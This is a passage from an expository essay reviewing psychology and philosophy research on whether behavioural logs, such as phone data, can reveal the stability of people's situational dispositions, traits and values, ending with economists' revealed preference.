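The predictors of procrastination, loneliness and studying differed greatly between students, and no two students had the same set. Signs of conscientiousness were among the most important predictors for only 10 to 15% of the sample, although psychologists usually associate procrastination with low conscientiousness. With so few reports and so many possible predictors, some of these differences must be due to chance. Beck and Jackson also leave open whether a student's predictors would stay the same over a longer period.

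The time of day and the day of the week, which every log records, added little. For most students, the best model left them out and used moods, events and perceptions of the situation instead. Beck and Jackson suggest that time may affect behaviour mainly through these other things. If so, a log's timestamps are useful only as rough clues to them.

### What a phone can tell about a situation

Mischel and Shoda distinguish nominal situations, such as a playground or an arithmetic test, from psychological features, such as being criticised. A pattern tied to a nominal situation may be stable but of little use for predicting behaviour elsewhere. Knowing that a boy becomes quarrelsome when adults criticise him helps predict his behaviour in more settings than knowing that he is quarrelsome in woodwork. Mischel and Shoda add that the features must matter to the person. If researchers sort situations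 by something she doesn't care about, her behaviour won't follow any pattern across them.

Psychologists have drawn up several lists of such features. A widely used one is DIAMONDS, named after the eight dimensions in the table below. In *Snapshots of Daily Life*, Schoedel, Kunz and colleagues (2023) tested whether phones can detect these features. Over 14 days, 455 people repeatedly reported whether each feature was present, while an app recorded data including their location, calls, headphone use and screen time. The researchers collected 9,790 reports, each paired with 1,356 phone measurements, and reduced the number of measurements to 136 before training their models.

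| Feature | Meaning | Share of reports | Correlation between prediction and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Something needs doing | 47% | 0.30 |
| Intellect | The situation calls for deep thinking | 27% | 0.18 |
| Adversity | There is a threat from outside | 5% | No better than baseline |
| Mating | The situation is sexually or romantically charged | 28% | 0.13 |
| Positivity | The situation is enjoyable | 73% | 0.08 |
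| Negativity | The situation causes unpleasant feelings | 19% | No better than baseline |
| Deception | Someone is being dishonest | 3% | No better than baseline |
| Sociality | Social contact is possible, needed or wanted | 57% | 0.13 |

The phone data predicted duty best, mainly because they indicated working hours. Only 0.4% of the situations in which the model predicted duty were at a weekend. The model would probably miss the duty felt by someone who spends every Sunday looking after a sick parent.

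The failures matter more, because three of the five situations in the camp study were unpleasant encounters. These would count as adversity or negativity, which the phones couldn't detect. A log may therefore record a person's response and miss the event that set it off. Other models and logs might reveal more. The models here had to work for people they had not been trained on, so they couldn't learn what being at home means to one particular person. A log that includes the text of messages also contains more clues, and a language model might well recognise a reproach in a message. But it would still have to work out whether the recipient took it as a reproach.

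Logs do contain stable personal patterns of another kind. *Behavioral consistency in the digital age* applies the camp method to records of phone use from 780 people over 28,692 days, treating each of 21 apps as a situation. It measures how often a person opened each app in a day and for how long, compared with the norm for that app. Profiles based on how often people opened each app correlated at 0.73 on average between two days from the same person, and at 0.30 between days from two different people. After training on six days from each person, a model identified the right person from a seventh day more than a third of the time, compared with about one time in 780 by guessing.

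These patterns are stable enough to threaten people's privacy, but they reveal less than the camp profiles about how someone responds to events. Opening an app is the person's own act, unlike teasing at camp, whose timing the child doesn't choose. Someone may open WhatsApp forty times a day because her friends use it, out of habit, or because she worries about missing something. One limitation noted in the paper is that the study did not look at what people did inside the apps, where most of the praise and criticism would occur.

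Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-situation consistency of mobile App users’ psychological needs*, went further and classified apps by the psychological needs they could satisfy. In the records of 1.7 million anonymous users, they found that choices classified this way were highly consistent across categories of app. This is a promising way to make log entries comparable across settings. Allport's objection also applies here, because the classification reflects the needs an app could meet, and a particular user may have another reason for using it. A runner might open a fitness app mainly to see what her friends are doing.

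### Broad character and local dispositions

Philosophers have used the same research to argue about whether people have character. In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtue such as compassion is a firm disposition that holds up under pressure and in unfamiliar circumstances. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, argues that people typically lack such "robust" traits. He begins with a 1972 experiment by Isen and Levin, who left a coin in the return slot of a public telephone for some callers. As each caller left, a woman working with the researchers dropped a folder of papers. Of the 16 callers who had found a coin, 14 helped her, compared with 1 of the 25 who had not.

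The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. At least two teams who repeated it in the 1970s found no such effect. The original also tested each caller only once, so it couldn't show whether any individual was consistent. But Doris relies on a much larger body of research, including Hartshorne and May's work with schoolchildren.

Gilbert Harman, another philosopher, argued in 1999 that there may be no character traits of the kind people ordinarily believe in. Doris leaves more room for individual differences. He accepts that people have "local" traits, which are lasting dispositions tied to particular kinds of situation. These may be as narrow as being "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate". A person can be disposed to be honest in one setting and dishonest in another. Doris thinks we could predict quite a bit of someone's behaviour from a reasonably complete list of her local traits,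 though broad labels such as "honest" wouldn't fit it.

Several philosophers have defended broader traits. In 2002 Gopal Sreenivasan objected to the honesty tests on much the same grounds as Allport. He argued that a child who sees nothing wrong with keeping a stray coin hasn't acted against his own idea of honesty. Rachana Kamtekar argued in 2004 that virtue lies in how a person reasons about her whole situation, so a good person may act differently in two cases that look alike to an observer. Doris considers the view that being virtuous means reliably noticing what matters morally, even if one sometimes fails to act on it. He replies that noticing also depends on the situation. In an experiment by Darley and Batson, for example, some people in a hurry seem not to have noticed that someone needed help.

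The camp study gives Doris good grounds for believing in local dispositions, and he cites it. But the camp situations were much broader than finding a coin in a telephone. Another child's teasing can happen at lunch, on a walk or at bedtime, so a lasting response to it is a disposition of medium breadth. The study also lends some support to Sreenivasan, because the researchers found stable patterns after asking people at the camp how they themselves described situations. It can't settle Kamtekar's claim, since the observers didn't record the children's reasons.

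Even a complete list of a person's local traits would not be a list of their values. Doris imagines a married person whose colleague, after a long flirtation, suggests dinner while the spouse is away. This person sincerely values fidelity but can't be sure of acting on it after a few glasses of wine. Doris advises declining the invitation. Someone who follows this advice expresses a value by choosing which situation to be in, but the log will show only an evening at home.

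### From a local disposition to a new situation

A local disposition supports a prediction only if the new situation has the feature that triggers it, the forecaster can recognise that feature, and the disposition has lasted. The model used earlier for averages roughly shows how much each condition matters. As before, suppose that lasting differences between people account for 0.15 of the variance in single acts, and that people's own ways of responding to situations account for another 0.15. For simplicity, assume that all of these responses depend on a single feature.

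A forecaster who knows only a person's average can then reach a correlation of about 0.39 with a new act. One who also knows her pattern exactly and recognises the feature perfectly can reach √(0.15 + 0.15), or 0.55. If the estimate of her pattern has a reliability of 0.47, as in the questionnaire studies, it captures only 0.47 of the 0.15 that the pattern adds. If the forecaster's reading of the feature correlates with the true one at 0.30, as the phones' predictions of duty did with people's reports, what remains is multiplied by a further 0.30², or 0.09.

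| What the forecaster has | Highest correlation with one new act |
|---|---|
| The person's average | 0.39 |
| Average, exact pattern, feature recognised perfectly | 0.55 |
| Average, estimated pattern, feature recognised perfectly | 0.47 |
| Average, estimated pattern, feature recognised as well as phones recognise duty | 0.40 |

In the last row, nearly all the benefit of knowing the pattern is lost. Longer observation would improve the estimate of the pattern, but even an exact estimate would raise the figure only to about 0.40 if the forecaster read the situation this poorly. In this example, better information about what situations mean to people would help much more than a longer log.

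The calculation also assumes that the new situation contains a feature the person has met before. Some new situations don't, and people are bad at predicting what they will do in them. Doris describes how Milgram asked people to predict the strongest shock they would give in his experiment. The average answer was about 150 volts, and nobody expected to go beyond 300. In a standard version of the experiment, the average was 360 volts, and 65% of participants went to the maximum of 450. A log of the participants' ordinary lives would have contained few situations in which an authority pressed them to hurt someone.

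When a situation is neither familiar nor wholly new, the best hope of predicting what someone will do is to find what several of their local patterns have in common. Suppose Ana turns down overtime, silences her work chat at eight and pays extra for the quiet carriage. None of these patterns alone shows whether she would take a lodger. If she does all three because she loves quiet, she would probably rather not, but if she is saving her energy for an evening course, she might welcome the rent.

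## Do traits and values last for years?

Observers at the summer camp watched the children for six weeks, and most other studies of if-then patterns have been shorter. An assistant might use a log that goes back ten years, so it also matters how long a disposition lasts. Psychologists have studied this by following the same adults for a decade or more, but they have nearly always used questionnaires about traits and values in general, not records of what people did.

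### Two kinds of change

Suppose Ana, Boris and Chen rate how important security is to them, from 0 to 10, at age 25 and again at 40. Here are two ways their answers might develop.

| | At 25 | At 40, if all three rise | At 40, if Ana and Chen trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Boris | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Chen | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Correlation with scores at 25 | | 1 | −1 |

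Rank-order stability is how well people keep their places relative to one another, and researchers usually measure it by correlating scores from two dates. If all three people rise by 3 points, everyone has changed but rank-order stability is still perfect. If Ana and Chen trade scores, the average stays the same even though the order is completely reversed.

In real groups, average scores tend to shift while people partly keep their ranking. Among the 244 medical students in *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, average agreeableness (roughly, how kind and cooperative a person is) rose by 0.72 standard deviations over six years, and the correlation between first and last scores was 0.50. Predicting that every student's score would stay the same would have ranked the students better than chance. But if the changes followed a bell curve, the prediction would have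 been too low for about three students in four.

### Traits

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 3,217 correlations between people's trait scores at two different times, taken from 152 studies and adjusted to a common interval of 6.7 years. The average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. At 0.74, the higher scorer of two people picked at random has about a 77% chance of still scoring higher nearly seven years later. For two children, the chance is about 60%.

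Later studies also find that the stability of people's trait rankings rises in early life, but their results differ on what follows. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a synthesis by Bleidorn and colleagues of studies published since 2005, covers 178,503 people and finds that this stability increases little after age 25. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (2022), by Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, finds that it peaks in middle age and then declines. In both papers, a trait score from someone's thirties is a much better guide to the next decade than one from their childhood. Bleidorn and colleagues also found that narrow traits are less stable than broad ones. This is a problem for an assistant, which usually needs to know something narrow, such as whether Ana minds being late.

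The raw correlations understate how long traits last, because some of the change in scores between two dates is measurement error. Replication Index (2019), a blog on research methods in psychology, puts the stability of traits over one year above 0.9 once error is removed. It also cites an estimate by Anusic and Schimmack that about 70% of the reliable differences between people are lasting and the rest are temporary. If so, the correlation between error-free scores would level off at around 0.7.

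Average levels of personality traits change more than most people expect. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. They rated the Big Five personality traits as more stable than nearly everything else on the list. The researchers then analysed panels that had followed 166,971 people in four countries. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, more than twice the change in household income.

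### Values

Researchers who measure values mostly use Schwartz's model, which has ten basic values in four groups. Schwartz arranges the ten in a circle, so that neighbours have compatible goals and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

| Group | Values | Shared goal | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Caring for other people, society and nature | Self-enhancement |
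| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Gaining success and a strong position | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Exploring, creating and taking risks | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Keeping life safe and predictable | Openness to change |

Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, also borders on self-enhancement, and some researchers leave it out of both groups. In one common questionnaire, people read short descriptions of imaginary characters, such as a woman who wants others to recognise her achievements, and rate how similar each character is to them. Researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of their scores, because someone who rates everything as important hasn't revealed their priorities.

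Several teams have given such questionnaires to the same people years apart. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues questioned 270 people in their twenties three times over eight years (*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, 2016). Leijen, van Herk and Bardi used seven surveys of 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 at the start (*Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, 2022). *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) summarises some shorter studies.

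| Source | Interval | Average rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Studies cited by Smallenbroek and Stanciu | 6 weeks | 0.75 |
| Studies cited by Smallenbroek and Stanciu | 1 to 2 years | 0.56 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | First 4 years | 0.69 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | Next 4 years | 0.77 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 12 years | 0.44 |

The 12-year correlation of 0.44 is low compared with those for traits, but most of the gap probably comes from measurement error and passing moods rather than lasting change. In the Dutch panel, the average correlation was about 0.54 over one year and 0.53 over three. If people's values had been changing quickly, the three-year figure would have been clearly lower, whereas error and moods lower the correlation as much after one year as after three. If hardly anyone's values changed within a year, then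 0.54 is roughly the reliability of the questionnaire, and the stability of the values over 12 years is about 0.44/0.54, or 0.81. This may be somewhat too high, because Leijen and colleagues used only people who answered every survey, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu point out that people who stay in a panel may differ from those who leave.

*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) also found high stability over three years among 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75. The exception was conservation among women, which was most stable at 50 and less stable after that. Teenagers' values are less settled. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports three-year correlations of 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value.

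An assistant that works only for Ana needs to know whether she still puts quiet above company, or security above adventure. It has little use for knowing how she ranks against other people. Leijen and colleagues also correlated each person's ordering of nine values in 2008 with their ordering in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47.

These correlations overstate how stable a person's distinctive values are, because people rank values similarly to begin with. Most of the Dutch sample rated benevolence high and power low, so two strangers' lists would partly match. In the study of adolescents, the average correlation between a teenager's earlier and later orderings was 0.66, but it fell to 0.45 when only the teenager's differences from the typical ordering were compared.

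Lake and colleagues measured 20 narrower values twice, two years apart, in 2,875 Australians, and found that the more important a value was to someone, the more stable it tended to be. Traits did not follow this pattern. If we could tell from a log which values matter most to Ana, we would also know which of her values are most likely to last.

Average priorities do shift, mainly in the first half of adult life. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed two samples of Germans for 18 and 26 years and found that all four groups of values kept changing until about age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important with age, and self-enhancement became less important. A log from Ana's early twenties may therefore be out of date even if she still ranks the same among her friends on each value.

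### Questionnaires and tasks

A log records what people do rather than how they describe themselves, so it matters whether measures of behaviour are as stable as questionnaire scores. Psychologists often measure behaviour with short tasks. In one test of self-control, people press a button as fast as they can but must hold back when a signal appears. In a test of risk-taking, they pump up a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump, but lose those earnings if the balloon bursts.

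Enkavi and colleagues, in *Large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (2019), noted that researchers often check the reliability of self-control questionnaires but rarely that of tasks. In the project that supplied their data, 522 people completed 22 questionnaires and 37 tasks, and 150 of them later repeated them all (the project is described in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*). The questionnaires generally gave similar results the second time, but the tasks often did not. *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* reports the same contrast in the wider literature, but adds that tasks depend less than questionnaires do on self-knowledge and on the wish to make a good impression.

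The largest comparison, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examined 358 measures of people's appetite for risk, with data from 579,114 respondents.

| Kind of measure | Example | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | How willing the person says she is to take risks | 0.61 |
| Reported frequency | How many times she drank alcohol in the past week | 0.60 |
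| Task | How often she picks the riskier of two lotteries | 0.25 |

Reported frequencies are the closest of the three to a log, although they rely on memory and honesty. The figures behind their average range from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethically risky acts. Smokers smoke every day, so a short period is enough to identify them. Acts that most people commit rarely or never may, by chance, appear in one month's record and not in the next.

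### Why a dependable task can rank people badly

Psychologists keep using tasks with low reliability because many of these tasks produce the same average result every time. Suppose a task measures how much longer people take to name the colour a word is printed in when the word spells a different colour. The true delay averages 60 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 10 between people. One session is short, so each person's measured delay also contains random error with a standard deviation of 20.

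In a group of 50 people, these errors largely cancel out, and the average delay will typically be within about 3 milliseconds of the true one. The experiment will work almost every time. But reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people:

10² / (10² + 20²) = 100/500 = 0.2

If the same 50 people are tested again a week later, their new scores will correlate with their old ones at only about 0.2. When an effect is nearly the same in everyone, it is easy to detect, but people differ too little to be ranked reliably by it. Measuring the delay by subtracting one response time from another makes this worse, because it removes lasting differences in general speed but keeps the errors in both times.

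By the Spearman-Brown formula, 16 sessions would raise the reliability from 0.2 to 0.8, so a log with thousands of entries need not be as unreliable as a ten-minute task. Pooling different measures can also raise reliability. Frey and colleagues gave people 39 measures of risk-taking and extracted a general factor from what the measures had in common. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, this factor had a reliability of 0.85 over six months, higher than that of any of the behavioural measures. Seven narrower factors, for areas such as health, traffic and work, accounted for the rest of what the model explained, so someone who drives fast may still be careful with money.

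But unreliability does not explain why different kinds of measure disagree. Bagaïni and colleagues found average correlations of about 0.1 or less between attitudes, reported frequencies and tasks. If attitudes and reported frequencies were two noisy measures of one disposition, they should correlate at about √(0.61 × 0.60), or 0.60. Some of the gap arises because the averages include pairs of measures from different areas of life, such as attitudes to investing and number of cigarettes smoked. Even so, two measures can both be stable for different reasons.

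Bagaïni and colleagues suggest several causes. How often people take a risk depends partly on opportunity, since people need access to a car to drive dangerously. Laboratory tasks may constrain people so tightly that their usual tendencies don't show, and some also test numerical skill. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* adds that people report in questionnaires what they are usually like, whereas tasks often measure the best they can do.

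### From a stable score to a stable log

If people's trait and value scores last for years, a long log of their behaviour may contain something equally lasting, depending on why the scores last.

People's answers may be stable because they keep the same picture of themselves. Ana may have thought of herself as a quiet person since school and go on saying so while her life gets noisier. Her answers would then stay the same even if her log changed. Wright and colleagues suggest that people see themselves and others through stable self-concepts, which could add to the impression that traits endure. But self-image can't be entirely fixed, since average answers change with age. Other people's ratings are also evidence against this explanation. In *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, ratings of someone's values by people who knew them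 were no less stable over three years than the person's own. However, friends can also hold on to old impressions, which they may have got from the person they are rating.

Stable surroundings, such as Ana's flat, job and early last bus, could keep both her log and her answers from changing, since she may describe herself by how she spends her evenings. An addiction can also keep behaviour stable on its own. Smoking was the most reliable of the reported behaviours, but many smokers wish they could stop.

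Only a stable disposition would carry over to new surroundings, but even a stable one might show up only faintly in the record, because people vary a good deal around their own averages from hour to hour. Lindner, Aschwanden and colleagues (2021), in *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, cite a study of younger people who ticked off specific acts each day, such as going out to socialise. Their trait scores were only weakly linked to the matching acts, with values from 0.13 to 0.27 on a scale similar to that of a correlation.

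The best way to separate these explanations is to follow people whose surroundings change. The medical students come close to this, since they all went through the same training, and their rankings on the five traits still correlated at 0.50 to 0.62 after six years. The shared training can't explain why those differences lasted, but differences in money, family and friends might. The correlations could also reflect a lasting self-image, because the traits were measured by questionnaire. Logs of the students' behaviour over the six years would have helped. If the students who went out most in their first year still went out most once they all worked hospital shifts and had similar amounts of money and free time, a disposition would be the most likely explanation.

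## How closely do people's values show in what they do?

A person can hold a value for decades, but a log of their behaviour will show little sign of it if they seldom act on it. Psychologists have studied how closely values and behaviour are linked by comparing people's questionnaire answers with what they do. Much of the early work concerned attitudes, which are likes and dislikes of particular things, such as a church or a political party.

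### General attitudes and single acts

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed studies that had measured both attitudes and behaviour. The correlations were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. He concluded that attitudes were far more likely to have little or no relation to behaviour than a close one. This conclusion caused an uproar among scholars, according to *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* (Frymier and Nadler, 2017). Mischel had made much the same criticism of traits in 1968.

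Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied in the 1970s that researchers had been comparing general attitudes with specific acts. A woman's attitude to religion sums up her feelings about many acts, but whether she went to church last Sunday also depends on the weather, her children and the distance. A general attitude should therefore predict a broad set of acts. To predict a single act, a researcher needs to ask about that act, in that setting and at that time. In their 1974 study, attitudes to religion correlated at about 0.14 on average with single religious acts, but at more than 0.6 with an index of 100 such acts.

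Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard tested the other half of the argument in 1979. They asked women about their attitudes and found out two years later whether the women had used the contraceptive pill.

| What the attitude question was about | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| The pill | 0.32 |
| Using the pill | 0.53 |
| Using the pill in the next two years | 0.57 |

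Values are more general than almost any attitude, so on this account they should predict single acts poorly and broad patterns of behaviour better. *Attitudes and behavior*, a review of the same literature, found that most studies reported positive correlations between the two. These were large enough to show an important connection, but too small for asking people to replace observing them. Since a correlation is the same in both directions, records of behaviour are no better a substitute for asking.

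### Values and everyday acts

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, chose acts in advance to express each of Schwartz's ten values, then compared how important people said each value was with how often they performed the matching acts. Both the participants and people who knew them reported on the behaviour. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the acts that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain some of these differences. For example, most people help their friends whether or not they rank benevolence highly, because others expect it.

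When researchers choose acts for their connection with a value, values and behaviour look more closely linked than they would in an ordinary log. Ewa Skimina, Jan Cieciuch and colleagues avoided this in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*. In their first study, 703 Polish adults reported how often in the past year they had done each of 209 things, from washing dishes to betting on sport. About two weeks later they completed a questionnaire on 19 values, which divide Schwartz's ten more finely. Most of the correlations between values and acts were weak, even after the researchers allowed for age and sex.

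| Act | Value with the highest correlation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a blessing at a meal | Tradition | 0.36 |
| Bought a book | Independent thought | 0.32 |
| Became intoxicated | Hedonism | 0.26 |
| Changed a habit to help the environment | Protecting nature | 0.25 |
| Washed dishes | Concern for equality and justice | 0.14 |
| Gave money to charity | Tradition, and the security of society | 0.13 |

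Giving to charity correlated at only 0.05 with concern for equality and justice, the value one might expect it to express. If the same is true where Ana lives, we can learn almost nothing from her donations about how much she cares about justice compared with other people.

For each value, the researchers also added up the ten acts most closely related to it. These totals correlated with the values at 0.25 to 0.45, averaging 0.32. Ajzen and Fishbein would predict this improvement over single acts, but part of it comes from luck, because the researchers picked the ten best acts out of 209 and tested them on the same people. If the acts were all unrelated to a value and to each other, the ten that happened to fit best in a sample of this size would still give a total that correlated with the value at about 0.28. Real acts overlap, which lowers the chance figure, but the results near 0.25 could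 still be mostly luck. The two highest correlations, 0.45 for tradition and for independent thought, are too high to be mostly luck.

Only four of the 19 values had a clear pattern of acts: independent thought, stimulation, tradition and protecting nature. Nine had no noticeable pattern. The list of acts included almost nothing about work or study and nothing about cooperation or conflict, so it could reveal little about achievement or benevolence. Many logs have the same gap, as when Ana's bank records every book she buys but not the afternoon she spent listening to a friend.

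Both projects relied on people's reports of their behaviour rather than recordings of it, so people's self-image may have raised the correlations. On the other hand, the highest answer option in the Polish study was "more than ten times in the past year", so daily and monthly readers got the same score, whereas a log would distinguish them.

The same group then collected reports closer to the time of the behaviour. For *Explaining everyday behaviours and situational context by personality metatraits and higher‐order values* (Skimina and Cieciuch, 2020), 374 people answered questions on their phones seven times a day for a week, beginning with what they had just been doing, which produced 13,873 descriptions of acts. Skimina's doctoral thesis, *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* (2020), reports that values and traits predicted these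 activities about equally well, but that the effects were small, partly because one week is a short time over which to add up behaviour. People who put openness to change above conservation did more travelling, shopping and listening to music. Her earlier data on the past year also support matching values to behaviour by generality, since broad groups of values predicted broad categories of behaviour better than narrow values did.

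The largest recent synthesis, Joyal-Desmarais's *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (2024), covers helpful and harmful conduct, using four datasets with 176,216 people in 78 countries. Its outcomes include attitudes as well as behaviour. Values and motives focused on other people went with more helpful and less harmful outcomes almost everywhere. Self-focused values and motives tended to go with more of both, though their link with helpfulness varied a great deal between countries. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* reports a similar result from 1,655 students who chose how to divide points between themselves and someone else. Those who chose generous or equal divisions placed more importance on benevolence, universalism and conformity. The link with conformity suggests that some people may share because they think they ought to.

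### Why the link is loose

Some situations give people little chance to act on their values. Psychologists call a situation strong when it gives everyone clear cues about what to do and pressure to do it, as a fire alarm does, and weak when it leaves the choice open. In theory, personality affects behaviour less in strong situations, but William Cooper and Michael Withey found little direct evidence for this in their 2009 review. Strict cultural norms may have a similar effect. *Perceived significant others values* describes the link between values and reported behaviour as far from stable, and cites Andrey Elster and Michele Gelfand, who found weaker links in countries with strict norms.

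Part of the effect is arithmetic. Suppose a value follows a bell curve and completely determines who performs an act, so that everyone above some level does it and nobody below that level does. If half of people do it, the act and the value will correlate at 0.80. If 95% do it, the correlation can't exceed 0.47, and if 99% do it, 0.27. The same limits apply to acts that only 5% or 1% of people perform. A correlation may therefore be low because nearly everyone acts alike, even when the value completely determines who performs the act.

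People also sometimes lack the means to act on their values. A tenant who cares about the climate can't replace her landlord's gas boiler, and her energy bills will look like those of a neighbour who doesn't care. In the phone study, participants described nearly a third of their acts as imposed by circumstances or by someone else.

Even a free choice usually means acting on some values at the expense of others. In the study of 209 acts, people who prayed often tended to rate tradition highly and hedonism low, while those who got drunk often tended to do the reverse. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* proposes using such patterns across the whole set of values to understand why people do something. That is a sensible way to study an act in a population, but it can't show which values a person put first on a particular evening. If Ana skips a friend's birthday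 to finish a report, the log records what she chose, but she may care deeply about both the friendship and the work.

Finally, one act can serve many values. In the phone study, people reported how important each of nine values had been during each activity. The analysis covered the acts that people had linked most strongly to a value. For 14 of the 17 most common kinds of activity, these links involved two or more values. For exercise, 20% of the links were to being better than others, 15% to enjoyment and 13% to avoiding danger. The other three kinds of activity were each linked mainly to one value, as watching television was to enjoyment.

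People can do the same thing because of opposing values. Participants linked creative hobbies both to caring for people close to them and to achievement, perhaps because some were singing in a choir and others were competing. If half of choir members join for company and half to excel, membership may correlate with neither value, even though each member has a strong reason to join. A longer record of rehearsals won't distinguish the two groups, and even a complete record of choices can leave a similar ambiguity.

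### From the act back to the value

Most of these studies ask how well values predict acts, but value inference runs the other way. Suppose an act and a value correlate at 0.30, and both follow a bell curve. The chance that someone above the median on the act is also above the median on the value is

1/2 + arcsin(0.30)/π ≈ 0.60

with the angle in radians. Out of 100 people, 50 do more of the act than the median person. About 30 of those 50 also hold the value more strongly than the median person, and 20 hold it less strongly.

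| Correlation between act and value | Chance of being above the median on the value, if above the median on the act | The same chance, if two standard deviations above average on the act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 55% | 62% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 74% |
| 0.45 | 65% | 84% |
| 0.60 | 70% | 93% |

The last column describes people who do more of something than about 98% of others. Extreme behaviour is better evidence than moderate behaviour, but at a correlation of 0.30 it is still misleading in about a quarter of cases. Adding up different acts raises the correlation, as it did for religion, if the acts all express the value and don't merely share a cause such as low income.

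These percentages describe how Ana compares with other people. Her own priorities are harder to find. Labelling each act in her log with the value it served and counting the labels would measure what daily life requires as well as what she cares about most. People spend much of the day eating, working and travelling, whatever their values. Skimina found that the order of importance people gave to values during their daily acts differed substantially from the order they gave on a general questionnaire.

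### Which acts are most telling

An act is good evidence for a value if people who hold the value are much more likely to do it than people who don't. Suppose half the commuters on Ana's line value quiet. On a rainy day, 90% of them stay at home, and so do 80% of the others. Learning that Ana stayed at home raises the chance that she values quiet from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose 20% of those who value quiet pay extra for the quiet carriage, compared with 4% of the others. If Ana pays, the chance rises from 50% to 83%. If she doesn't, it falls only to about 45%, since most people who value quiet don't pay either. Across all the commuters, paying correlates with valuing quiet at just 0.25, so an act can be strong evidence for a value even when the correlation between them is modest.

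Skimina concludes from her results that values are most likely to correlate with how often people do something when many people could do it but only those who hold the value bother, as with religious practice in Poland. Prayer also shows that an act can bring a value to mind without being a sign that the person holds it more strongly than others do. People who were praying at the time often said that caring for those close to them mattered at that moment, perhaps because they were praying for those people, but people who prayed frequently did not value such care more than others did.

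Some evidence suggests that freely chosen acts reveal more about a person's values than imposed ones. According to Skimina, the values people reported during chosen acts followed the pattern of compatible and conflicting values that Schwartz's theory predicts, but those they reported during imposed acts did not. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how the values fit together, not how accurately anyone could infer them. Participants also had to say which acts they had chosen, whereas a log of an employee's late nights at the office wouldn't show whether her manager had insisted on them.

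The case for treating unusual acts as better evidence of a person's values rests more on logic than on data. In a 1961 experiment, Edward Jones and colleagues played students a recorded interview with a man supposedly applying for a job. The students were more confident about what he was really like when he described himself as the opposite of what the job required. This shows how observers reason, but not that they are right, since a man who behaves oddly in an interview may have misunderstood the question.

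Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer found in German surveys that concern for the environment predicted easy acts, such as recycling, better than demanding ones, such as giving up a car. A demanding act may still be strong evidence of a person's values. Most people who hold the value won't do it, which lowers the correlation, but those who do may hold the value unusually strongly. Testing this would require comparing the values of people who made the sacrifice with those of people who could have made it but didn't. It would also require knowing how hard the sacrifice was for each person, since giving up a car is easy for someone who lives beside a station and hates driving.

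## Does a complete record of choices determine the preferences behind it?

A longer log would solve some of these problems. If Ana's log ran forever, accidents would average out, and even her rarest acts would appear often enough to count. Suppose, then, that an analyst knows exactly how likely she is to do each thing in every situation she meets. Her preferences are identifiable if only one set of preferences fits both these probabilities and the analyst's assumptions. Economists studied identifiability long before computer scientists did.

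### Revealed preference

In the 1930s, economists explained what people bought by its utility, roughly the satisfaction it gave, which nobody could observe. Paul Samuelson complained in a 1938 article that much of even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept" and proposed starting from purchases instead. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. A consistent shopper will then never buy the second when she can afford the first.

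Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*. Suppose Ana spends €40 a week on four boxes of noodles at €5 and two pizzas at €10. The price of noodles then rises to €8 and the price of pizza falls to €4. Her old order would still cost €40, but she switches to two boxes of noodles and six pizzas. She chose the new order when she could still have bought the old one, so by Samuelson's reasoning we can tell that she is better off without asking her.

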